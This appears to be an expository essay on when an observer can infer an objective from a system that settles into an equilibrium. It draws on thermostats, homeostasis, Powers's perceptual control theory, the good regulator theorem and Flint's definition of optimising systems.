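# Inferring Objectives from Systems That Settle into Equilibria

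## Feedback, equilibria and what it means to infer an objective

Many systems, including thermostats, living bodies, animals and trained neural networks, settle into a particular state and return to it after a disturbance. People who watch such a system readily say that it aims at that state. Researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), physiology, philosophy and machine learning have all had to ask when it is sound to infer an objective from behaviour in this way. An objective, or goal, is whatever the system pursues, regardless of where that objective resides.

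A heated room shows most of the difficulty. Suppose it stays at 20 degrees Celsius all day, and an observer must say whether something is aiming at 20 or whether heating and heat loss merely balance there. The outside air is at 5 degrees, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than that. One possibility is that a radiator with no controls gives out a constant 1,500 watts. The room also loses 1,500 watts at 20 degrees, so its temperature stays there; a warmer room would lose more heat than it gains and cool down, and a colder one would warm up. Another possibility is that a thermostat controls a unit that can heat and cool, and the unit supplies 1,500 watts plus 900 for every degree the room is below 20, or minus 900 for every degree above. This room also settles at 20. The thermostat brings it back ten times as fast, other things being equal, but an observer with only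 the thermometer readings can't use that to tell the two cases apart, because a room with a thermostat and ten times the heat capacity would return to 20 at exactly the same rate as the room with the radiator.

### States, rules of change and attractors

Dynamical systems theory has terms for what the two rooms have in common. A *state* lists the quantities that determine what happens next. For the room in steady weather, temperature is enough, while a marble in a dish requires both position and velocity. The *rule of change* takes each state to the one that follows it. Mathematicians write it as x′ = F(x) when time goes in steps, and as an equation for dx/dt when time is continuous. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from one starting point. An *equilibrium* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x or dx/dt = 0.

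A marble at rest at the bottom of the dish is at equilibrium, and so is a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl. Only the first equilibrium is stable, meaning that the marble returns to it after a small push. The bottom of the dish is also an *attractor*, which is a state, cycle or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. Without friction, the marble would repeat whatever swing it began with forever, and nothing would attract it. A cycle can be an attractor too. The mechanism of a pendulum clock gives the pendulum a small kick on every swing, so after a nudge the pendulum returns to its usual swing and never comes to rest. If the dish has two hollows with a ridge between them, each hollow has its own *basin of attraction*, which is the set of all starting states from which the marble ends up there.

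Friction also reduces the marble's total energy, from its height and motion, until the marble stops. A quantity that never increases along a system's trajectories is called a *Lyapunov function*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An observer can describe any system that has one as minimising it.

It is easy to describe a system that settles into an equilibrium as minimising something. Take a country that loses a tenth of its people every decade and takes in a million immigrants over the same period. Counting in millions, the rule is n′ = 0.9n + 1, and the equilibrium is ten million, where losses equal arrivals. A population of 20 million goes to 19, then 18.1, then 17.29, and the gap to ten million shrinks by a tenth each decade. That gap is a Lyapunov function, so it is correct to say that the country minimises its distance from ten million people, even if nobody there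 has ever thought of that figure. The square of the gap, or any other quantity that rises and falls with it, would work equally well, so the mathematics doesn't even determine a single quantity that the country minimises.

Settling also destroys evidence. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, point out that stable systems and goal-directed ones share equifinality, meaning that different initial states lead to the same final state. An observer who arrives after the room has settled sees a flat line at 20 and can't tell from it how wide the basin is or how hard the system would resist a push.

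### Two kinds of equilibrium

In thermodynamics, "equilibrium" means the state of greatest disorder, which a system approaches when nothing enters or leaves it. The room with the plain radiator is at equilibrium only in the dynamical sense, since 1,500 watts constantly pass through it. Living things must also keep out of thermodynamic equilibrium to stay alive. Gordon Pask's *An Approach to Cybernetics* describes a man in dynamic equilibrium with his environment while his body continually builds up and breaks down its own material. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) quotes the physiologist A. V. Hill, who in 1931 called the steady state of membranes and tissues "very far from equilibrium" and attributed its maintenance to a continual expenditure of energy. From here on, "equilibrium" has the dynamical sense unless the text says otherwise.

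Using energy to maintain a state does not show that a system has a goal. Heylighen and Joslyn come close to treating it as the criterion when they write that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed one must actively intervene to hold a state that would not be an equilibrium otherwise. This classifies the marble and the thermostat correctly, but the plain radiator is harder to classify. It uses energy all day, and without it the room would not stay at 20, yet 20 is only the temperature at which heat loss matches supply. Whether that state would be an equilibrium "otherwise" also depends on whether the observer counts the heater as part of the system. The most important word in their formulation is "intervene", which excludes the plain radiator because it gives out the same heat whatever the temperature.

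### Negative feedback and homeostasis

In negative feedback, as Bechtel and Bich define it, a control mechanism detects that the output of a process has departed from a target and acts on the process to bring the output back. James Watt's governor for steam engines is the standard example. When the engine speeds up, two weights on a spinning spindle swing outwards, a linkage closes the steam valve a little, and the engine slows; when it runs too slowly, the weights fall inwards and the valve opens. The physiologist Harold Hammel put the same arrangement into an equation for body temperature in 1965:

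R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

Here R is the body's current metabolic level, R₀ its basal level, T the measured temperature and T_set the target, or *set point*. The response is proportional to the error, just as the thermostat in the example adds 900 watts per degree.

Physiologists have also used "negative feedback" more loosely. A 1965 textbook quoted by Bechtel and Bich describes it as a deviation in one direction that meets a reaction in the opposite direction. The room with the plain radiator fits this description, because it loses more heat as it warms, and the country with its emigrants fits it too. Negative feedback in this sense is hardly more than stability. Only the strict definition includes a target, so showing that a system opposes disturbances establishes negative feedback only in the loose sense.

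The idea that bodies hold their own conditions steady is older than the engineering vocabulary for it. From the 1850s onwards, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that the tissues of a higher animal live in an internal environment, the *milieu intérieur*, rather than in the outside world. This environment consists of blood plasma, lymph and the fluid between the cells. In 1878 he distinguished three forms of life. Life is latent in seeds and "oscillating" in plants and cold-blooded animals, where it speeds up and slows down with the surroundings. Birds and mammals have a "free and independent life" because they keep the water, heat, oxygen and reserves of their internal environment roughly constant whatever the weather. Bernard described this constancy as an aim, writing that all the vital mechanisms "have only one object, that of preserving constant the conditions of life" inside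 the body.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon named the phenomenon. In 1925 he set out some tentative principles, the first of which is an inference from an equilibrium. He wrote that in an open system subject to countless disturbances, the existence of a steady state is "in itself evidence that agencies are at hand keeping the balance". The country in the population example is also an open system that would recover from a war or a famine, and a death rate and a flow of migrants keep its balance. Cannon's inference is reasonable if "agencies" means processes that oppose change, but not if it means something that has the steady state as its aim.

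Cannon mostly meant the weaker thing. His main example, published in 1929, was blood sugar, which ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range, some glucose flows into loose connective tissue and returns when the blood level drops, while the liver and muscles convert some into glycogen for storage. Below 70, the body turns glycogen back into glucose. Serious symptoms appear only at about 45, and above 180 glucose spills over into the kidneys. As Bechtel and Bich observe, nothing in this account compares a measured level with a stored number. Cannon also noted in 1925 that in some cases the body lets a variable drift between limits and uses its more complex reactions only beyond them. So an observer who studies small disturbances may see no regulation, even in a body that would respond vigorously to large ones.

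Walter Cannon introduced the word *homeostasis* for the stability of the organism in 1926, in a volume honouring the physiologist Charles Richet. His 1929 paper explains that he avoided "equilibrium" because it already had an exact meaning for simple physico-chemical states in closed systems. He chose "homeo-", from the Greek for "similar", over "homo-", "same", because it allows for some variation. The idea reached a wider public through *The Wisdom of the Body*, published in New York in 1932, which soon became a classic (Oberhauser and Arminjon, 2024, *Walter B. Cannon, de la sagesse du corps*).

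Historians disagree about how much of the later engineering picture physiologists already had. *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008) traces regulation by negative feedback back to Bernard's ideas and finds it in settled form in Cannon's work. Bechtel and Bich hold that the cyberneticists of the 1940s narrowed a broader notion, in which the aim was to keep the animal able to carry on its activities and feedback to a set point was one of several means. The details of the glucose example favour Bechtel and Bich. The dispute matters in practice because physiologists still argue over whether the body stores a set point for temperature or has only a *balance point*, a resting value that opposing processes produce without a stored target.

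### What an adaptive system adds

Experience alters the rule by which an adaptive system changes. An ordinary thermostat responds to a cold room the same way every morning. One that records how long the house took to warm up yesterday, and uses that to start the boiler earlier today, will respond differently to the same temperature after a week of use.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, thought we should be careful about saying that a system changes its own rule. According to the annotated bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, he argued that if the rule depends on the system's current state, the observer has discovered a different rule from the one first supposed, and only an input from outside can change that rule. On this view, the learning thermostat follows one fixed rule over a larger state, which includes its stored timings as well as the temperature.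 It is also correct to say that the thermostat changes its rule, and calling it "adaptive" usefully separates the quantities that change quickly from the slower ones that govern how they change. Ashby built this division into his homeostat, a machine whose upper level reorganised the lower one at random, according to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022).

An attractor can move even when nobody has touched the controls. Last winter's temperature record is therefore evidence about the rule the thermostat followed then, and that rule may have changed since.

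### The inference problem

An observer who wants to infer a system's objective starts from trajectories, which are records of how the state changed from one or more starting points. Sometimes the observer also intervenes by changing the state, the surroundings or part of the mechanism, and watches what follows. The resulting claim about what the system pursues has to predict behaviour in conditions that the evidence did not cover. Otherwise, "it aims at 20 degrees" would only restate the thermometer readings.

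The two rooms illustrate the requirement. Warming either room by five degrees and seeing it return to 20 is no evidence of an objective, because both rooms do this. But if the outside air falls from 5 degrees to −5, the room with the plain radiator settles at 10 degrees, where it again loses 1,500 watts. The room with the thermostat settles at 19, where the unit supplies 2,400 watts and the room loses 2,400. The prediction that the room will stay at 20 is therefore wrong by ten degrees for the first room and one degree for the second. A weaker thermostat would have settled somewhere in between, so even in this simple case the evidence for an objective varies in strength.

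Heylighen and Joslyn allow an objective to be a single value, a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between roughly 35 and 40 degrees, or a function that ranks all states from better to worse. An objective can also move, so a system can have a goal without settling anywhere. For example, a heat-seeking missile keeps changing course to reduce its distance from a fleeing aircraft.

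An observer must also choose how broadly to state the objective. Someone who has watched a healthy person for a month may conclude that the body aims at 37 degrees, but this fails to predict that the same person will shiver and pile on blankets at 38 during an infection. Bernard's broader objective, keeping the internal conditions in which the tissues can work, is consistent with the fever but predicts temperature less precisely. It still limits how high the temperature should go. Bechtel and Bich note that a rise of one or two degrees to fight an infection serves this objective, but a rise of four or five does not. Often several objectives fit everything observed so far. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available observations single out one objective or leave several equally good candidates.

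In machine learning, the same problem arises for a *policy*, the rule that maps an agent's situation to its action. This rule is often a trained network. A *reward function* is the numerical score that training increases, or that an observer infers to explain a policy. A policy and its surroundings form a dynamical system because each action changes the situation the policy responds to next.

There have been four main views of where a system's goal resides. The first is that the goal is a set point, a target value that the system stores and compares with the current value. The second places the goal in the system's dynamics, as the state to which the system returns, whether or not any part of it represents that state. The third places the goal in the process that selected the equilibrium, such as evolution, training or trial and error. The fourth places it in an observer's description of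 the system, which is judged by how well it explains and predicts what the system does.

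## The view that a goal is a stored set point

If a goal is a stored target, and the gap between that target and the current state drives the system, an observer can identify even a goal that the system never reaches. Suppose a boiler fails and the room settles at an equilibrium of 8 degrees. The thermostat is still set to 20 and still signals for heat, so an engineer who opens its casing can work out where the temperature would go if the boiler worked. The view also removes an old difficulty about purpose, which is that a goal seems to have to act backwards in time if it is a future state. A thermostat's setting exists before the heating comes on, so it can be an ordinary cause of the heating.

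### Purpose as control by error

The modern discussion begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the article grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The article calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. It reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour in which the margin of error between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does.

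"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines have purposes. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but nothing in its own working makes it reach a target. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. The paper also excludes the clock, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. The usual swing of a pendulum clock is an attractor, so on this account a system can have an attractor without having a purpose.

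Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence from physiology was a movement disorder. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the result, not each muscle movement. A patient with a diseased cerebellum looks normal at rest, but when he carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that steers by error swings in the same way if it overshoots each correction, so they suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. A smooth, successful reach would have been much weaker evidence, since a movement planned in full beforehand could look identical.

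The 1943 article, however, doesn't require anything to be stored. Its method deliberately leaves out the internal structure of the object, and it defines error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", which an observer still has to interpret. The article also leaves the role of feedback somewhat unsettled. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, and the article classes this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it also proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if signals from the frog before the strike are enough to meet that requirement, and in that case no error controls the strike itself.

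### Taylor's objections

The main dispute about the article appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) pointed out that the article defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also argued that a torpedo tied by a rope to a ship would count as teleological if the ship pulled it in, because the rope corrects every deviation and the torpedo eventually hits the hull.

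The 1943 classification excludes the roped torpedo because it restricts purpose to objects that supply the energy for their own movement, and here the ship supplies it. But this restriction doesn't exclude a torpedo that carries the winch itself and reels itself in along the rope, since that torpedo is active. It still has no part that registers how far off course it is and steers accordingly, but one has to look inside the torpedo to establish that.

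In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They argued for their own view with an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. In his rejoinder in the same issue, Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire, and repeated his doubt that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on a human purpose.

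Taylor's doubt is reasonable. Suppose the car hits the man and then runs into a wall. The car reached both conditions, and hitting the wall is the more final one. We could ask a human driver which he meant to hit. In the guided car, we could inspect the controls and find that they compare the man's bearing with straight ahead and turn the wheels by the difference. A stored target therefore meets Taylor's challenge without appealing to belief or desire, but we have to give up the claim that behaviour alone is enough to establish a purpose.

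### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers put the target inside the system. His perceptual control theory, set out in the 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, describes a loop in which a sensor turns a variable in the environment into a perceptual signal. A *comparator* subtracts this from a reference signal, his term for the set point, and the difference is the *error signal*. The error drives the system's output. Both the output and outside disturbances act on the variable that the sensor measures. In the diagram of the loop in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a dashed line separates the system from its environment, and the controlled variable is on the environment's side.

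Powers (1978) complained in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book had led psychologists to misread cybernetics. The diagram labels the wanted value "input", which is natural for a machine because its user sets that value from outside, but psychologists took the input for a stimulus. In an animal, internal processes set the wanted value, known as the reference signal, and Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." An experimenter has no direct access to this signal.

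He also insisted that control systems control their inputs and let their outputs vary. If someone leaves a lamp burning next to the thermostat, the sensor stays at 20 while the rest of the room goes cold. An observer who described the goal as a warm room would predict this wrongly, because the thermostat controls only the sensor reading.

How well a loop protects its input depends on its *loop gain*. This is the change in output per unit of input, multiplied by the change in input that each unit of output produces, and it is negative when the system opposes disturbances. Powers showed that a disturbance which would shift the input by d on its own shifts it by only

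d / (1 − loop gain)

once the system responds. In the room with the thermostat, 900 extra watts per degree of cooling and a hundredth of a degree of warming per watt give a loop gain of −9. That is why the room cooled by only 10/(1 + 9), or one degree, when the outside air fell by 10. The plain radiator has a loop gain of zero, so its room took the whole disturbance. In Powers's experiments, people moved a control stick to keep a bar of light in place on a screen while a computer disturbed it. Their loop gain was typically at least 30 in size, so about 3 per cent of each disturbance got through.

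The derivation assumes nothing about what is inside the system, so a large negative loop gain does not prove that the system stores a reference. Powers looked for proof in people's ability to change the value they defend while the screen and controls stay the same. A person who can hold the bar level with a mark can also decide to hold it slightly above the mark, and a pilot can keep the artificial horizon off centre to lose height.

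If Powers is right, the usual way of studying behaviour can mislead badly. A bird whose eyes can't move in its head turns its head to follow a bug, and the angle of the head matches the angle of the bug almost perfectly. Any bird that keeps the bug's image still on its retina will show the same match, because geometry fixes how far the head has to turn. The match therefore doesn't show that the bird's nervous system contains an exact rule for turning angles into muscle contractions. Powers called the mistake of inferring such a rule the behavioural illusion.

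Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its intake at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. If each pellet again takes 10 presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, pressing should fall to 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers reported that observation supports both patterns, except perhaps on extreme schedules. Someone who saw the pressing double might attribute it to a change in the rat rather than in the lever.

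Perceptual control theory arranges these loops in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher loop is the reference signal of a lower one. The loop that brings the glass to the mouth keeps resetting the arm position that lower loops maintain, and those loops reset the muscle tensions that still lower ones maintain. So the movements can differ each time while the glass arrives at the same place. The highest loops have no loop above them to set their reference signals, so Powers relied on inherited reference values for conditions inside the body. A stored set point can't by itself explain why those values are what they are.

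Some feedback loops don't fit the diagram. Steven Byrnes, criticising an attempt to base all of psychology on such loops, gives the example of hypothalamic neurons that promote hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them, and they affect appetite, heat production and pain tolerance. Byrnes has no doubt that this is feedback control, but he finds a set point, a comparator and an error signal in it only in a loose sense. He also mentions people who don't drink now so that they won't need the toilet later. The error in the relevant loop is zero when they decide. A defender of set points could reply that they act on a predicted error, like the cat in Rosenblueth and colleagues' example that runs to where the mouse will be, but then the loop needs a way to predict as well as a target.

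### The test for the controlled variable

Powers used rubber bands to illustrate his method for finding out what a system controls without opening it up. In the version that Living Control Systems' *Do it yourself* describes, two people each hold one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together in the middle. The controller keeps the knot exactly over a mark on the table while the experimenter disturbs it. The experimenter moves smoothly and not too fast, because nobody can correct a movement that is faster than their reaction time.

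Now suppose the experimenter doesn't know what the controller is doing. She guesses that the controller is keeping the knot still, then picks a disturbance and works out what it would do if nothing resisted it. With identical bands, pulling her end 10 centimetres outwards should move the knot 5 centimetres if the other finger stays still. She pulls, and the knot moves only 2 millimetres. If it had moved the full 5 centimetres, she would have needed a new guess, but something has cancelled nearly all of the expected effect. She looks for the cause and finds that the controller's finger has moved back 9.6 centimetres. She can also cover the knot with a card. If the knot starts to wander, the controller's sight of it was part of the loop.

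Another possible explanation is that the controller is merely copying her movements in mirror image, which would also keep the knot in place. To test this, she can double the band on the controller's side, which makes it twice as stiff. When she moves 10 centimetres, a controller who is mirroring her will still move 10 and the knot will shift, while a controller who is protecting the knot will move only 5. She can then slide the paper with the mark on it to see whether the knot follows the mark or stays over the same spot on the table.

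*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists a related prediction of the theory, that a well-controlled input will have no reliable statistical relationship to the output. The knot barely moves while the finger moves all over the table. An observer who searched the records for the strongest correlate of the finger's movement would pick the experimenter's hand and miss the knot.

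The test depends on an accurate prediction of what would happen without resistance. The rubber bands in the example halve the movement of the knot even when nobody is controlling it, and an experimenter who forgot this would mistake their effect for control. Even with a correct prediction, the test doesn't show whether the system stores a value. The marble in the dish also resists pushes, but it does so because of the dish's shape, and nothing senses where the marble is. Systems with many opposed processes are harder to judge than the marble.

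Another proposed sign of a goal is that different means lead to the same end. In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) group together all the lower-level operations that produce the same outcome relative to a goal, and treat such groups in organisms as evidence of feedback control from a higher level. Their example is an enzyme that two species of bacteria build quite differently. In living cells, each version can replace the other without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions. This interchangeability seems too weak to show control by a target. The room with the plain radiator would also stay at 20 if someone replaced the radiator with three 500-watt ones, even though nothing in the room compares the temperature with anything.

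### Does good regulation require a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, appeared to prove that every successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. If so, an observer could infer something about the inside of a system from the fact that it regulates successfully. In the paper's set-up, the system produces events with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds to each, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, which means roughly that the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these best regulators always gives the same response to the same event.

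The proof starts with a regulator that responds to one event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. That regulator could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response with the more common outcome, so it is not among the best. A best regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep just one of them without doing worse. This gives a function from events to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model because the responses are an image of the events, possibly with some detail missing.

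This is a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Suppose an unheated room is at 10 degrees on cold nights and 20 on mild ones, and a heater can be off or add 10 or 20 degrees. Adding 10 on cold nights and nothing on mild ones gives 20 every night. Adding 20 on cold nights and 10 on mild ones gives 30 every night. Both regulators are perfect by the theorem's standard, which doesn't depend on the temperature anyone wants. In a cellar unaffected by the weather, a heater stuck on one setting would also be perfect, and its "model" of the weather would assign the same setting to every night. The theorem also allows the regulator to respond directly to the event, so the regulator never has to infer anything hidden.

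Control theory has a stronger result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. To remove the error completely for a whole class of disturbances, even when the system's properties shift slightly, a controller must have in its feedback loop a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. The thermostat that let the room fall to 19 lacks such a copy. If it had an integrator, which keeps increasing the heat as long as any error remains, the temperature could only settle at exactly 20, with the unit supplying the full 2,500 watts that the room loses. The integrator holds its value when the error is zero, just as a constant disturbance holds its value. To cancel a daily rise and fall in the outside temperature, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. In both cases the copy concerns how the weather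 changes, and the figure of 20 is elsewhere in the controller.

Two papers from 2025 give the 1970 idea a firmer basis. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. The theorem covers agents that have to infer what they can't see. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the heater in the cellar, so the result is no evidence that some part of the agent holds a model.

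Jonathan Richens and colleagues, in *General Agents Need World Models*, consider an agent that accepts many different goals and performs nearly optimally on all of them, in an environment whose state it can fully observe. They show that anyone with access to the agent's policy can recover the probabilities that govern the environment, with greater accuracy when the agent's goals involve longer sequences of steps. Roughly, one offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an action succeed at most k times in 100 tries or making it succeed more than k times. If the agent's preference switches when k is around 30, the action succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. An agent that handles only immediate goals need not contain this information.

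Here the model belongs to the agent's policy, which is an advance on the 1970 result, but the model is still not a stored goal. The goals in the theorem are instructions that arrive from outside, and the proof extracts the knowledge that serves all of them equally. Similarly, a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets is the same whatever address the passenger gives. Conversely, an ordinary thermostat stores a target but has no real model of the weather.

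### Intervening on the stored value

The most direct way to find a stored goal is to change it and see what happens. In 2026, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposed intervention-based tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. The proposed tests cover systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models.

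To test whether a change altered a stored set point, the experimenter has to check that the equilibrium shifts and then disturb the new state. The shift alone doesn't distinguish the two heated rooms, because turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 moves its room to 21.8 degrees, and raising the plain radiator from 1,500 to 1,700 watts moves the other room to 22. The same cold spell as before then lowers the room with the thermostat to 20.8 degrees and the other room to 12, which shows that only the dial changed a value that the system then acted to maintain.

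A toilet tank passes the same test. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve changes the level to which the tank refills after every flush. Anyone who holds that goals are stored set points must either accept that the float's position on a metal link represents a water level or explain what more representation requires. The hunger neurons are harder to test in practice because they have no obvious dial. Signals from the stomach, gut and fat cells all affect eating, so an experimenter would have to find a change that moves the level the body defends rather than one that only adds another disturbance.

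## The view that a goal is a state the system returns to

Nobody can find an internal setting for hunger, perhaps because the body doesn't have one. On the second view, eating could still have a goal, because a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite disturbances, even if no part of it stores or represents that end.

Biologists observed equifinality, the tendency to reach the same end state from different starting points, before they had a theory of it. In the 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo and found that each could still grow into a complete larva. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, this equifinality led Driesch to believe that natural science could not explain life. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a founder of systems theory, argued only that equifinality separates organisms from physical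 devices. But a marble also reaches the bottom of a dish from any point on its side, and supporters of the second view have put much of their effort into explaining what an organism has that the marble lacks.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined goal-directed behaviour through a relation he called directive correlation. When a goalkeeper faces a penalty, for example, the kicker's strike determines where the ball goes and, because the keeper watches the strike, also affects where the keeper dives. The keeper makes a save only if the dive matches the shot. The dive is directively correlated with the shot, with the save as the goal, if the two match and would also have matched across a range of other strikes. The definition does not mention intention. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel's remark that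 Sommerhoff wanted one account to cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by different causal routes when circumstances differ. Nagel combined this with persistence. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel calls a system plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions, and persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. The standard example is mammalian blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When drinking or sweating changes the proportion, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

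These criteria also help an experimenter decide which variable to disturb. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which might keep the light, the oxygen supply or something else steady. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's suggestion that experiments with artificial lamps can show that the goal is a constant level of light. Okasha thinks the evolutionary advantage probably lies in something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. If a goal is a state the system returns to, the light level is still the goal, because the plankton's movements restore it.

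### Goals as attractors

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen lists five traditional signs of a goal: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback. He explains all five by treating a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, using "equilibrium" in the thermodynamic sense.

An attractor A with basin B accounts for most of the features associated with goal-directed behavior. By definition, the rule of change takes every state in B towards A. Equifinality is this property applied to two starting states, and plasticity follows because the trajectories from those states can take different routes. Persistence follows because the rule responds only to the present state. If something knocks the system into another state on its way to A, it goes to A from there, provided the new state is still in B. Its deviation from A eventually shrinks, which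 is negative feedback in the loose sense that requires no target. Because a state includes every quantity in the system, the kidneys and the muscles settle together, and an observer sees concerted action.

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, models perfect control even more simply, as a function that sends every state to the desired one. He likewise treats a goal-state as an attractor in his models of adaptation.

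This reasoning covers disturbances that change the state but not those that change the rule. Opening an oven door and warming the room by five degrees changes the room's state. A cold spell changes the rule for the room's temperature, which is why the room with the plain radiator settled at 10 degrees instead of 20. So we can't tell whether the room persists in a goal until we decide which disturbances count.

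### Optimising systems

The AI researcher Alex Flint deals with this by including the surroundings in the system. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad basin towards a smaller set of target configurations, even when perturbed along the way. The system is physically closed, so it contains both the optimiser and what is being optimised. In the example of the two heated rooms, the weather becomes part of the state. If the target is a room between 18 and 22 degrees, both systems recover from an open oven, but only the one with the thermostat stays within the target range during the cold spell. Flint measures robustness partly by the number of directions, such as oven heat or weather, in which a system tolerates disturbance.

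His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)², and subtracts a thousandth of that slope from x. An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and the program repeats the step until the slope is almost zero, which happens when x is near 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the next step gives 2.916, and the program eventually returns to 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after a change like this.

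Flint takes the basin to be every number that the variable can hold, but the basin of the program he prints is smaller. If it starts at −1, the program goes to −1.414, which is another attractor. If it starts at 0, it stops at once because the slope there is zero, and if it starts at 25, it overshoots further with every step. So even for eight lines of code, seeing the program recover from one disturbance doesn't establish how wide the basin is.

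The definition also applies to builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. It excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a nudge, and moving billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if someone shifts one of them.

According to Flint, an optimising system may or may not have a stored target. He calls a robot that moves a vase retargetable, because changing a few of its memory registers can send the vase elsewhere. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is somewhere between the two, because a new leaf shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

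### Bottle caps and fish traps

Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected that some definitions of optimisation would make a bottle cap an optimiser. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than they would without it. Flint replies that the target set must be smaller than the basin, and here the two are the same, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

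This is a good answer for the cap, but the verdict changes if we replace the bottle with a fish trap whose entrance lets fish in but not out. Fish that wander at random will eventually end up inside, so the basin is larger than the target set, and a fish put back outside will probably wander in again. The trap therefore qualifies, although nothing steers fish towards it. Butterfield's model of adaptive control has the same structure, since a system in it changes at random until it hits its goal and then stays there. He concedes that this doesn't deserve the name "control" or "feedback", and adds that a more elaborate version could include steering.

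Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Robustness belongs to the whole system. But people who attribute goals usually want to know whose goal it is, and they often can't work that out from Flint's definition.

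### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is a simpler case that meets the criteria. It is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent because it returns after a push, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel admitted that if the marble qualified, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything.

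To solve this, Nagel required the controlling variables to be independent, so that within limits each could have any value whatever the values of the others. Okasha traces this solution to Sommerhoff. The goalkeeper meets the requirement because physics allows him to dive right when the ball goes left, and his dives match the shots only because of how he is built and trained. The marble fails it because its position on the slope fixes the force that pulls it back.

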